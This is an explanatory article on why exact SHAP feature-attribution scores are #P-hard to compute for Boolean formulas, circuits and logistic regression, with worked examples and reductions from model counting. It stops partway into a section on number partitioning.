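# Hardness results for exact Shapley explanations of neural networks and linear classifiers

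## What is an exact SHAP score, and what does it mean to call it #P-hard?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining one prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input feature a number, called its SHAP score, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the scores show how far the applicant's income, age and existing debt each moved the output up or down. Lloyd Shapley published the underlying formula in 1953 as a rule for splitting a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on several earlier attempts to apply it to predictions, with features as the players.

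*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) divides practical SHAP methods into two groups. Some approximate the scores and scale well but give no formal guarantee. Others are exact but work only for simple model types and under extra assumptions. Proofs, most of them published since 2020, show that the scores are #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard") to compute for many ordinary models, which explains why no general exact method has appeared.

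### The formula

Take a model $f$ with $n$ features, and an input $x$ whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition $S$ is a set of features held at the values they have in $x$. A value function $v$ gives each coalition a payoff $v(S)$, which in SHAP is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With all features known, the payoff is simply $f(x)$. With none known, it is the model's average output. The SHAP score of feature $i$ is

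$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket measures how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ joins the coalition.

The coalition weights can be interpreted by revealing the features one at a time in random order. In exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders, the members of $S$ come first, then feature $i$, then everything else. So the weight of $S$ is the probability that the features revealed before feature $i$ are exactly those in $S$, and the score is the average change in expected output when feature $i$ is revealed. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions and 1/3 for the pair, which add up to 1.

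Lundberg and Lee justify this average by axioms. In their theorem, the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with three properties, the first being that the scores sum correctly. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) identifies a gap in this argument. A rule that always uses one fixed order of the features also has the three properties, but it can give nearly the whole payoff to the last feature in that order. Also requiring symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features get equal shares, closes the gap. The axioms still determine only the averaging and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, leave the choice of value function open.

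### Three ways to fill in the missing features

A model usually cannot run on a partial input, so the value function has to supply values for the features outside the coalition. Three versions of this function are most common in the complexity literature.

- **Conditional SHAP** averages the model's output over inputs from the data distribution that agree with $x$ on $S$, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$.
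- **Interventional SHAP** keeps the values of $x$ on $S$ and draws the other features from the distribution without regard to those values, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
- **Baseline SHAP** replaces the missing features by the values of one fixed reference input $r$, so $v(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S})$.

Lundberg and Lee used the conditional version as their definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard but notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be estimated. Marzouk and colleagues observe that popular programs such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional scores instead.

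Interventional and conditional SHAP can give very different scores for the same input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the two binary features are always equal and each value is equally likely. For the input (1,1), interventional SHAP gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0. Conditional SHAP gives them 1/4 each, because learning the second feature reveals the first. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. That seems correct for someone auditing whether a model uses a forbidden feature. In a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but conditional SHAP still gave them nonzero scores. Someone asking what a feature reveals about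 the prediction might reasonably want the conditional score.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional and interventional SHAP coincide when the features are independent, since knowing some features then gives no information about the others. A distribution with independent features is called a product distribution. The simplest one on binary features is the uniform distribution, where every input is equally likely. Many of the hardness proofs assume a product distribution, so they cover both versions of SHAP.

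The features must be independent in the distribution being used, though. Suppose half the data points are (0,0), half are (1,1), and the model multiplies its two features. The average output is 1/2. If an analyst preserves how often each feature equals 1 but treats the two features as independent, the average drops to 1/4, which changes the total that the scores must add up to.

Mixing up the versions has led to a wrong claim about running time. The inventors of TreeSHAP stated that it computes conditional scores for decision trees in polynomial time. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2022) refutes this with six data points: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. Of the three points whose second feature is 0, two have first feature 0, so a conditional average should weight the two possible outputs by 2/3 and 1/3, but TreeSHAP weights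 each by 1/2.

### A worked example: x1 OR x2

The example model is the classifier "x1 OR x2", which outputs 1 when at least one of its two binary features is 1. Each of the four possible inputs has probability 1/4, and the input to explain is (1,1). The features are independent, so the conditional and interventional values are the same. For comparison, the last column uses baseline SHAP with reference input (0,0).

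| Coalition | Inputs to average over | Value, uniform inputs | Value, baseline (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 | 0 |
| x1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With $n=2$ both coalition weights are 1/2. Feature x1 can arrive first, which raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, or second, which changes nothing. Its score is

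$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac18,$$

and by symmetry $\phi_2=1/8$ as well. The two scores sum to 1/4, which is the output 1 minus the average output 3/4.

Scores can also be negative. For the input (1,0), knowing only that x2 is 0 lowers the expected output to 1/2, and the same calculation gives x1 a score of 3/8 and x2 a score of −1/8. The scores again sum to 1/4.

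Baseline SHAP with reference (0,0) gives each feature 1/2 on the input (1,1). Each of the other three references gives both features 0, because the output is already 1 at the reference and stays 1 as features switch to their input values. Averaging over the four references yields (1/2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/8, the same score as before. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves the general identity that interventional scores are the average of baseline scores over reference inputs drawn from the distribution.

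### Why the scores add up

The sum in the example came out right because of the efficiency property: the SHAP scores of all features add up to the model's output on the explained input minus its average output. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. The proof takes a few lines. Fix one order of the features, say $1,2,\dots,n$, and add up the changes as the features appear:

$$[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)]+[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})]+\dots+[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{n\})].$$

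Every intermediate value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The same holds for every other order, and an average of $n!$ equal totals is that same total. Since each feature's score is its average change over the orders,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f].$$

In the OR example, the order x1, x2 gives x1 a change of 1/4 and x2 a change of 0, and the reverse order swaps these values. The proof doesn't assume independence or a particular kind of model. For baseline SHAP, the last term becomes the output on the reference input, $f(r)$. Rearranging the equation recovers the average output from the scores, which is how SHAP is linked to counting.

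### From a slow formula to a hard problem

Brute force is enough to compute SHAP scores for a small model. With $n$ binary features there are $2^n$ coalitions, and under the uniform distribution the value of a coalition $S$ is the model's average output over $2^{n-|S|}$ inputs. Computing all the values takes $3^n$ model evaluations, counting repeats, which is 9 for the OR example and about 206 trillion for 30 features.

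A slow formula does not show that the problem is hard, because a faster method may exist. For an OR of $n$ features, all equal to 1 in the explained input, every feature has the same score by symmetry. The average output is $1-2^{-n}$, so efficiency gives each score as $1/(n2^n)$ without a sum over coalitions. For models that return the maximum of $M$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee describe a similar shortcut that reduces the running time from order $M2^M$ to order $M^2$. Showing that a class of models has no such shortcut requires complexity theory.

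That theory counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning bounded by some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the certificate. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. An example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, since one falsifying assignment proves that the answer is "no". P lies inside both classes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

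Valiant (1979) introduced #P, a class of counting problems, in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*. It contains the functions that count the certificates of an NP problem. Its best-known member is #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. For example, "x1 OR x2" has 3 satisfying assignments. The same task for a classifier is to count the inputs it accepts, and both tasks are called model counting.

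Counting the solutions to a problem can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Valiant's example uses formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. Such a formula is false whenever everything in any one clause is false, so a falsifying assignment is easy to find, but counting all of them is as hard as any problem in #P.

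### Reductions and #P-hardness

Such comparisons of difficulty use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method for solving A that may call a solver for B, counting each call as one step. If B had an efficient algorithm, A would have one too, so B is at least as hard as A.

A reduction sometimes needs only one call to the solver. Bun (2023), in *#P-Completeness, Permanent, Toda's Theorem*, reduces counting for CNF formulas to counting for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which swaps the roles of AND and OR. The negation of a CNF formula is easy to write as a DNF formula, so the reduction calls the DNF solver to count the assignments that satisfy the negation, then subtracts that count from $2^n$. For "x1 OR x2", the negation "NOT x1 AND NOT x2" has one satisfying assignment, so the original formula has 4 − 1 = 3.

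Other reductions need many calls. A common method is to encode the unknown numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree $d$, call the solver to evaluate the polynomial at $d+1$ points, and solve linear equations for the coefficients. The lecture chapter *#P-completeness* notes that most proofs in the field use this kind of interpolation, which is a major reason for defining #P-hardness with reductions that allow repeated calls.

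A problem is #P-hard if every function in #P reduces to it, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P, as #SAT does. Functions in #P output counts, but SHAP scores can be fractions or negative numbers, so computing them is called #P-hard rather than #P-complete. To prove #P-hardness for a class of models, it is enough to show how to solve one #P-hard counting problem using a program that outputs exact SHAP scores for those models.

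### Computing a score or comparing it with a threshold

Van den Broeck and colleagues distinguish computing the scores of all features from deciding whether a given feature's score exceeds a threshold $t$. The second task is a yes-or-no problem, so hardness results for it are usually stated as NP-hardness or coNP-hardness, while #P-hardness refers to computing the score itself.

A solver for the first task also handles the second, and a solver for the second can often handle the first by binary search. Consider a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 on $n$ uniform binary features. Each coalition value is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two no larger than $2^n$, and each weight is a whole number divided by $n!$. Every score is therefore a multiple of $1/(n!\,2^n)$ between −1 and 1. For $n=2$, there are 17 possible scores, the multiples of 1/8, and five threshold questions are enough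 to find the right one. For 30 features, 139 questions are enough. Bun uses the same kind of search to recover an exact count from a solver that can only tell whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

The search needs the freedom to vary $t$. A program that can only tell whether a score is above 0 may reveal much less.

#P-hardness is also stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. A polynomial-time solver for #SAT could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by checking whether the count is above zero. Toda's theorem, which Bun's notes sketch, shows that such a solver would also make every problem in the polynomial hierarchy solvable in polynomial time. This hierarchy is a tower of classes that starts with NP and coNP and seems to be far larger than either.

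### What counts as the input

Marzouk and colleagues define an instance of the SHAP problem as the model, the distribution of the features, the input to be explained, and the index of the feature to be scored. For baseline SHAP, a reference input replaces the distribution. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the size of the instance's description and the number of features.

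The problem becomes hard when the classifier's description is short compared with the number of inputs it covers. A formula with 30 variables may fit on one line, but a table of the same classifier's outputs has $2^{30}$ rows. When a classifier with $n$ variables is given as a table, the brute-force method runs in time polynomial in the table's size, because the number of evaluations, $3^n$, is about the 1.6th power of $2^n$.

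The complexity of computing a SHAP score also depends on how numbers are written. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) write each probability as a fraction with a binary numerator and denominator, and model weights are usually written the same way. A weight of 1,000,000 then takes only 20 binary digits, so an algorithm whose number of steps grows in proportion to the weight's value takes exponential time in the length of its input. This difference between a number's value and its length matters for linear classifiers.

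If a problem is hard on a set of instances, it is also hard on any larger set that contains them. A hardness proof for the uniform distribution therefore covers the class of all product distributions, and it shows that the difficulty does not come from complicated probabilities. When features are dependent, the difficulty can come from the distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature, under a naive Bayes distribution in which the other features are independent of one another given that feature. Deciding whether the feature's conditional SHAP score exceeds a threshold is NP-hard, even though its interventional score is simply its value minus its mean. A claim that "SHAP is hard" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model, the value function and the distribution.

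### What a #P-hardness proof rules out

No one has proved that #P-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. That conclusion assumes that FP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time, differs from #P, as almost all complexity theorists believe. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time program could count a formula's satisfying assignments and so decide whether it has any, which would make P equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late 2026. Assuming that FP differs from #P is, if anything, safer than assuming that P differs from NP, because FP and #P might differ even if P equals NP, as *#P-completeness* notes.

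#P-hardness also describes a class of models, never a single model. Arenas and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for DNF formulas, even under the uniform distribution. Yet the formula "x1 OR x2" is in DNF, and computing its scores took two lines of arithmetic. If FP and #P differ, the theorem implies that every exact algorithm for the whole class takes more than polynomial time on some formulas as they grow. It does not identify those formulas or establish how common they are.

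## Why do exact SHAP scores reveal how many inputs a Boolean classifier accepts?

A Boolean classifier takes $n$ features, each equal to 0 or 1, and outputs 1 to accept an input or 0 to reject it. Under the uniform distribution, its average output is the share of the $2^n$ possible inputs that it accepts. By the efficiency property, the SHAP scores of all features for a single input sum to the classifier's output on that input minus this average. Subtracting the sum of the exact scores from the output therefore gives the average, and multiplying by $2^n$ gives the number of accepted inputs, which is #P-hard to compute for many kinds of classifier.

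### The counting identity

Let $M$ be the classifier, $x$ the explained input and $\#M$ the number of inputs that $M$ accepts. Each accepted input adds $1/2^n$ to the average output and each rejected input adds nothing, so $\mathbb{E}[M]=\#M/2^n$. The efficiency property then becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=M(x)-\frac{\#M}{2^n},$$

and solving for the count gives

$$\#M=2^n\Bigl(M(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\Bigr).$$

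Arenas and colleagues prove this identity for every Boolean classifier and every explained input. Explaining a different input changes the individual scores but not the number of accepted inputs. If the classifier accepts $x$, the scores add up to the share of inputs it rejects. If it rejects $x$, they add up to minus the share it accepts.

Arenas and colleagues say the identity follows from well-known properties of Shapley values. Bertossi, Li and colleagues had already used the same subtraction in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) to prove hardness for one narrow family of formulas.

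### A three-variable example

The DNF formula "(a AND b) OR c" accepts an input if c is 1, or if a and b are both 1. When the input to explain is (1,1,1), the value of a coalition of features is the share of inputs the formula accepts among those where every feature in the coalition is 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | Inputs left | Accepted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
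| b | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| any two | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feature a raises the value from 5/8 to 3/4 when it arrives first (weight 1/3), and from 3/4 to 1 when it arrives after b (weight 1/6). In every other case it changes nothing, so

$$\phi_a=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}.$$

By symmetry, b has the same score. Feature c raises the value from 5/8 to 1 when it arrives first, and from 3/4 to 1 when it arrives second, after either a or b. Its score is

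$$\phi_c=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac5{24}.$$

The three scores add up to 3/8, so the identity gives $8\,(1-3/8)=5$ accepted inputs. Listing them confirms the count: (1,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1).

The rejected input (0,0,0) gives the same count. For this input, a and b each score −1/12 and c scores −11/24. The scores sum to −5/8, so the count is $8\,(0+5/8)=5$.

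This hand calculation is circular because the first row of the table already contains the count. The identity becomes useful when a program supplies the scores. A few additions and one multiplication then turn them into the count, whatever method the program used.

The relation can be checked against published scores. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for conference submissions with four binary features. It accepts a submission that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result, or both a new framework and nice applications. The later journal version gives SHAP scores for an accepted submission that has every feature except the deep result. The scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing deep result, and 15/64 each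 for the framework and the applications. They add up to 11/16, so the classifier should accept $16\,(1-11/16)=5$ of the 16 possible submissions. Counting them directly also gives five, four with a deep result and one without.

### From the identity to a hardness proof

The identity yields a reduction from model counting to SHAP. The reduction runs the classifier on any one input, calls a SHAP solver for that input's $n$ scores, and applies the identity. Apart from the solver's own work, this takes polynomial time if running the classifier on one input does, as is the case for formulas and circuits. So whenever model counting is #P-hard for a class of classifiers, computing SHAP scores for that class is #P-hard too, even under the uniform distribution.

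Later papers reuse this reduction for other models. For example, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to neural additive models, which run a separate small network on each feature and add up the outputs.

The reduction uses all $n$ scores, but a user may want only one, such as the effect of income on a loan decision. Computing one score is also #P-hard. If a program could compute any chosen feature's score in polynomial time, running it once for each feature would give all $n$ scores, and therefore the number of accepted inputs, in polynomial time.

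This argument applies to a program that must score any feature the user names. Some scores are easy to compute, such as that of a feature that never occurs in the formula, which is always 0. But always asking about the first feature doesn't make the task easier, because renaming the variables can put any feature first.

The reduction also needs very precise scores, because the factor $2^n$ magnifies their errors. With 30 features, an error of $\delta$ in every score can shift the computed count by $30\cdot2^{30}\,\delta$. Rounding to the nearest whole number is guaranteed to give the correct count only if $\delta$ is below about $1.6\times10^{-11}$. The identity alone therefore gives no evidence that computing scores to within a percentage point is hard, although a separate proof for DNF formulas rules out efficient approximation with a small relative error.

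### DNF: easy to satisfy, hard to count

A DNF formula is an OR of AND terms, so making any one term true satisfies it. This is possible for any term that doesn't contain both a variable and its negation.

Counting the inputs that satisfy a single term is just as easy, because a term that fixes $k$ of the $n$ variables accepts $2^{n-k}$ inputs. The difficulty comes from overlaps between terms. In the example, "a AND b" accepts two inputs and "c" accepts four, but the formula accepts five rather than six, because (1,1,1) satisfies both terms. The textbook correction, inclusion-exclusion, subtracts the overlaps of pairs, adds back those of triples, and so on. For $m$ terms it can involve $2^m-1$ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 terms.

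Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that model counting for DNF formulas is #P-hard. An efficient algorithm is also unlikely because it could decide whether a DNF formula is true under every assignment, which is as hard as any problem in coNP. A formula with $n$ variables is true under every assignment exactly when its count is $2^n$.

The identity reduces model counting to computing SHAP scores, so computing exact scores for DNF formulas is #P-hard. It is also #P-hard for CNF formulas, whose model-counting problem is the standard #P-complete problem. A SHAP solver for either kind of formula can be used for the other, because negating a formula of one kind gives a formula of the other. Negation changes every coalition value $v(S)$ to $1-v(S)$, which only reverses the sign of each score.

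### Monotone and Horn formulas

Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute for much simpler formulas. The theorem of Bertossi and colleagues concerns monotone 2CNF formulas, in which every clause is an OR of two variables and no variable is negated. Setting every variable to 1 always satisfies such a formula, but Valiant's 1979 paper on enumeration and reliability problems proved that counting all the satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

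Representing the formula as a graph shows why the count is difficult. The graph has a node for each variable and an edge for each clause, and each satisfying assignment corresponds to a set of nodes that touches every edge. The formula "(a AND b) OR c" is equivalent to "(a OR c) AND (b OR c)", so its graph has one edge from c to a and another from c to b. Four sets that contain c touch both edges, as does the set {a, b}, so the total is again five. In a large graph, the choice at one node restricts the choices at its neighbours, and no known efficient method accounts for how these restrictions spread through the graph.

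Bertossi and colleagues explain the input in which every feature is 1, which a monotone formula always accepts. The share of accepted inputs is then 1 minus the sum of the scores. Their distribution comes from a dataset. It preserves how often each feature takes each value but treats the features as independent. Two rows, one all zeros and the other all ones, are enough to produce the uniform distribution. Computing the scores exactly is therefore hard even when the dataset is this small and simple and the solver has the whole formula.

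Counting accepted inputs is also #P-hard for monotone 2DNF formulas, which are ORs of terms with two variables each. Swapping AND and OR turns a monotone 2CNF formula into a monotone 2DNF formula. The new formula accepts an input exactly when the old one rejects the input with all bits flipped, so the two counts add up to $2^n$. In the example, the swap gives "(a AND c) OR (b AND c)", which accepts 8 − 5 = 3 inputs. Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023) point out in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* that counting remains #P-hard even if the variables form two groups and every term takes one variable from each. The swapped example has this form, with a and b in one group and c in the other.

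A Horn formula is a CNF formula whose clauses each contain at most one variable without a negation. For example, the clause "NOT a OR NOT b OR c" expresses the rule "if a and b, then c". Horn formulas are popular for rule-based systems because simple chains of deductions are enough to decide whether one is satisfiable. Negating every variable in a monotone 2CNF formula gives a Horn formula, since each clause then contains only negated variables. The new formula accepts an input exactly when the original accepts that input with all its bits flipped, so both accept the same number of inputs. Counting the inputs that a Horn formula accepts is therefore also hard, and Van den Broeck and colleagues include Horn formulas, along with monotone 2CNF and 2DNF, among the formulas for which exact SHAP scores are #P-hard.

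These results suggest that a readable model isn't necessarily easy to explain. A reader can check by hand why a list of two-variable rules accepted a particular input. The SHAP scores are harder to compute because they depend on how that input compares with all the others, which requires knowing how often the rules all hold at once.

### Why circuits need to be both deterministic and decomposable

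A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which one gate's output can feed several others. Two properties simplify counting. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of every AND gate depend on disjoint sets of variables. When the features are independent, the probability that the gate outputs 1 is therefore the product of the probabilities that its inputs are 1. In a deterministic circuit, no two inputs of an OR gate can be 1 at once, so their probabilities add up. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for SHAP scores on circuits with both properties.

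The formula "(a AND b) OR c" is decomposable, because its only AND gate combines two different variables. It is not deterministic, because the input (1,1,1) makes both sides of the OR gate true. Adding the probabilities of the two sides, 1/4 and 1/2, would therefore give 3/4 instead of the correct 5/8. Rewriting the formula as "c OR (NOT c AND a AND b)" makes it deterministic without changing the inputs it accepts, and the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 now add up to 5/8. The circuit for conference submissions separates its cases in the same way, so that a paper with a deep result never counts twice.

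Rewriting a large formula this way can take a great deal of computation. Every DNF formula becomes a decomposable circuit once we delete the terms that contain both a variable and its negation. Since the problem is hard for DNF formulas, decomposability alone does not make it tractable.

Arenas and colleagues prove that neither property is enough without the other, using De Morgan's laws:

$$x\wedge y=\neg(\neg x\vee\neg y),\qquad x\vee y=\neg(\neg x\wedge\neg y).$$

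Any circuit can be rewritten without AND gates by replacing each one with an OR gate that has a NOT gate on every input and on the output. An AND gate with $m$ inputs needs $m+1$ new NOT gates, so the rewriting takes linear time. The new circuit accepts the same inputs as the original, and it is decomposable because the definition of decomposability restricts only AND gates.

An efficient SHAP solver for decomposable circuits could thus compute the scores for an arbitrary circuit, and the identity would convert them into the number of inputs the circuit accepts. Counting these inputs is #P-hard for arbitrary circuits, because every formula is also a circuit. The proof for deterministic circuits is similar, but it removes all the OR gates instead, which makes the circuit trivially deterministic.

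Removing the OR gates from "(a AND c) OR (b AND c)" gives

$$\neg\bigl(\neg(a\wedge c)\wedge\neg(b\wedge c)\bigr).$$

This circuit is deterministic because it has no OR gates, but it isn't decomposable because c appears on both sides of the outer AND gate. The same step turns "(a AND b) OR c" into $\neg(\neg(a\wedge b)\wedge\neg c)$, which is both deterministic and decomposable. That formula is easy because each variable occurs only once.

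The De Morgan argument may look like a loophole, since it relies on placing NOT gates anywhere in the circuit. Some definitions only allow negation directly on variables. The hardness survives this restriction. For decomposable circuits, DNF formulas already have the required form. For deterministic circuits, start from a CNF formula and rewrite each clause so that its alternatives exclude one another. The clause "x OR y OR z" becomes

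$$x\vee(\neg x\wedge y)\vee(\neg x\wedge\neg y\wedge z).$$

A clause with $k$ literals grows to at most about $k^2$ literals. The rewritten formula accepts the same inputs, and all its OR gates are deterministic. The AND gate that joins the clauses is still non-decomposable if the clauses share variables. A polynomial-time SHAP algorithm for these restricted circuits would therefore let us count the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula.

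### When the distribution or the value function changes

The sum of the scores gives the number of accepted inputs only if that number can be worked out from the average output. If the distribution is the dataset itself, with each row equally likely, the average output is easy to compute by running the classifier once on every row, so the scores aren't needed to find it. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional SHAP scores can be #P-hard for such empirical distributions too, but this hardness cannot come from computing the average output.

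Bertossi and colleagues used an empirical distribution in their experiments because of their hardness theorem. On a credit-risk dataset with 23 features, their exact algorithm averaged 19.8 seconds per applicant, compared with 0.78 seconds for the approximate method KernelSHAP. The exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but it saves time by abandoning a branch of its search once the average output over the matching rows equals the output on the explained input.

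Baseline SHAP breaks the link to the number of accepted inputs in a different way. Its scores sum to the output on the explained input minus the output on the reference input, rather than minus the average output, so computing the sum takes only two runs of the classifier. For "(a AND b) OR c" with input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0), the baseline scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. They add up to 1, as they would for any formula that accepts (1,1,1) and rejects (0,0,0).

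Baseline scores can still be hard to compute individually. Kara and colleagues study the Shapley value of a variable in a Boolean function when all variables outside the coalition are 0, which is baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference. They prove that computing these values and counting models are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, for any class of functions closed under replacing variables with ORs of new variables. The reduction needs this replacement because the sum of the scores contains too little information to determine the model count.

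The two-group DNF formulas meet the closure condition. If "a1 OR a2" replaces a in the term "a AND c", multiplying out gives "(a1 AND c) OR (a2 AND c)", which is again an OR of terms with one variable from each group. Since counting the satisfying assignments of these formulas is #P-hard, computing baseline SHAP for them is also #P-hard, at least with this input and reference.

For a product distribution that isn't uniform, the sum of the scores gives the probability of acceptance, which is a weighted count of the accepted inputs. Conversely, for product distributions, Van den Broeck and colleagues show how to compute all the SHAP scores in polynomial time with a solver for the model's expected output, so computing the scores is no harder than this weighted counting.

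## Why are the scores easy for linear regression but hard for logistic regression?

A linear regression model outputs a weighted sum of the features, and a logistic regression model passes such a sum through the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each SHAP score for linear regression takes one subtraction and one multiplication, but applying the logistic function makes the scores #P-hard to compute, even for binary features under the uniform distribution.

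### The formula for linear regression

Let the model be $f(x)=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$. If the features are independent, the value of a coalition $S$ uses the actual values of the features in $S$ and the means of all the others:

$$v(S)=w_0+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins the coalition, only its own term changes, from $w_i\mu_i$ to $w_ix_i$. The change is the same for every coalition, so averaging over coalitions has no effect:

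$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

As Van den Broeck and colleagues note, Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave a closed formula for the scores in linear regression in 2014. For the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with uniform binary features, the input (1,1,1) has scores 1/2, 1 and 3/2. They sum to 3, the output of 6 minus the average output of 3.

The formula is this short because a linear model has no interactions, so the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. The product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction. For the input (1,1), revealing $x_1$ raises the product's expected value by 1/4 if $x_2$ is unknown and by 1/2 if $x_2$ is known, so the score has to average over both cases.

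The scores can stay easy to compute when features have nonlinear effects, as long as each effect involves a single feature. In a generalized additive model, a separate function $f_j$ transforms each feature before the weighted sum, and the same argument gives the score $w_i(f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i])$. *Additive Models Explained* proves that these scores can be computed in polynomial time when each feature has a fixed number of possible values. But if a feature can take exponentially many values and $f_i$ is a neural network, computing $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ is #P-hard.

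Computing interventional scores efficiently for linear regression doesn't require independent features, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional and baseline scores can still be computed in polynomial time when the data come from a hidden Markov model, a distribution in which a chain of unobserved states links the features. Conditional scores for the same models become #P-hard, because knowing some features changes the expected values of the others differently for each coalition.

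### How the logistic function creates interactions

The logistic model $F(x)=\sigma(-3+2x_1+2x_2)$ has two uniform binary features. The weighted sum inside $\sigma$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the positive class's probability to the negative class's. Switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the log-odds. But it raises the probability of the positive class from 0.047 to 0.269 when $x_2=0$, and from 0.269 to 0.731 when $x_2=1$.

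With the logistic function, using each feature's mean also gives the wrong average probability. The average log-odds is −1, and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.269, but the average of the four probabilities is 0.329. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ probabilities to average.

Under a product distribution, the scores are as hard to compute as this average, up to polynomial factors. The efficiency property gives the average from the scores, and Van den Broeck and colleagues recover the scores from average outputs by interpolation. Suppose the explained input is all ones and feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$. Let $V_k$ be the sum of the values of all coalitions with $k$ features. For any $z>0$, replace each $p_j$ by $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ and write $\mathbb{E}_z$ for the new average. Then

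$$V_0+V_1z+\dots+V_nz^n=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f].$$

For the classifier "x1 OR x2" under the uniform distribution, the right-hand side is $(1+z)^2-\tfrac14=\tfrac34+2z+z^2$. The coefficients match the coalition values computed earlier, which are 3/4 for the empty coalition, 1 + 1 for the two single features and 1 for the pair. In general, $n+1$ average outputs determine all the coefficients. Finding the coefficients for the remaining features, once with feature $i$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, is enough to compute feature $i$'s score, because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size.

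*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) sorts models by the same test. Linear regression passes because its average output equals its output at the feature means. Showing that logistic regression fails requires proving that its average output is hard to compute.

### Number partitioning

The proof starts from number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether some subset of given whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ has the same sum as the remaining numbers. For (1,2,3) the answer is yes, because 3 = 1 + 2. The problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to NP and is NP-hard.

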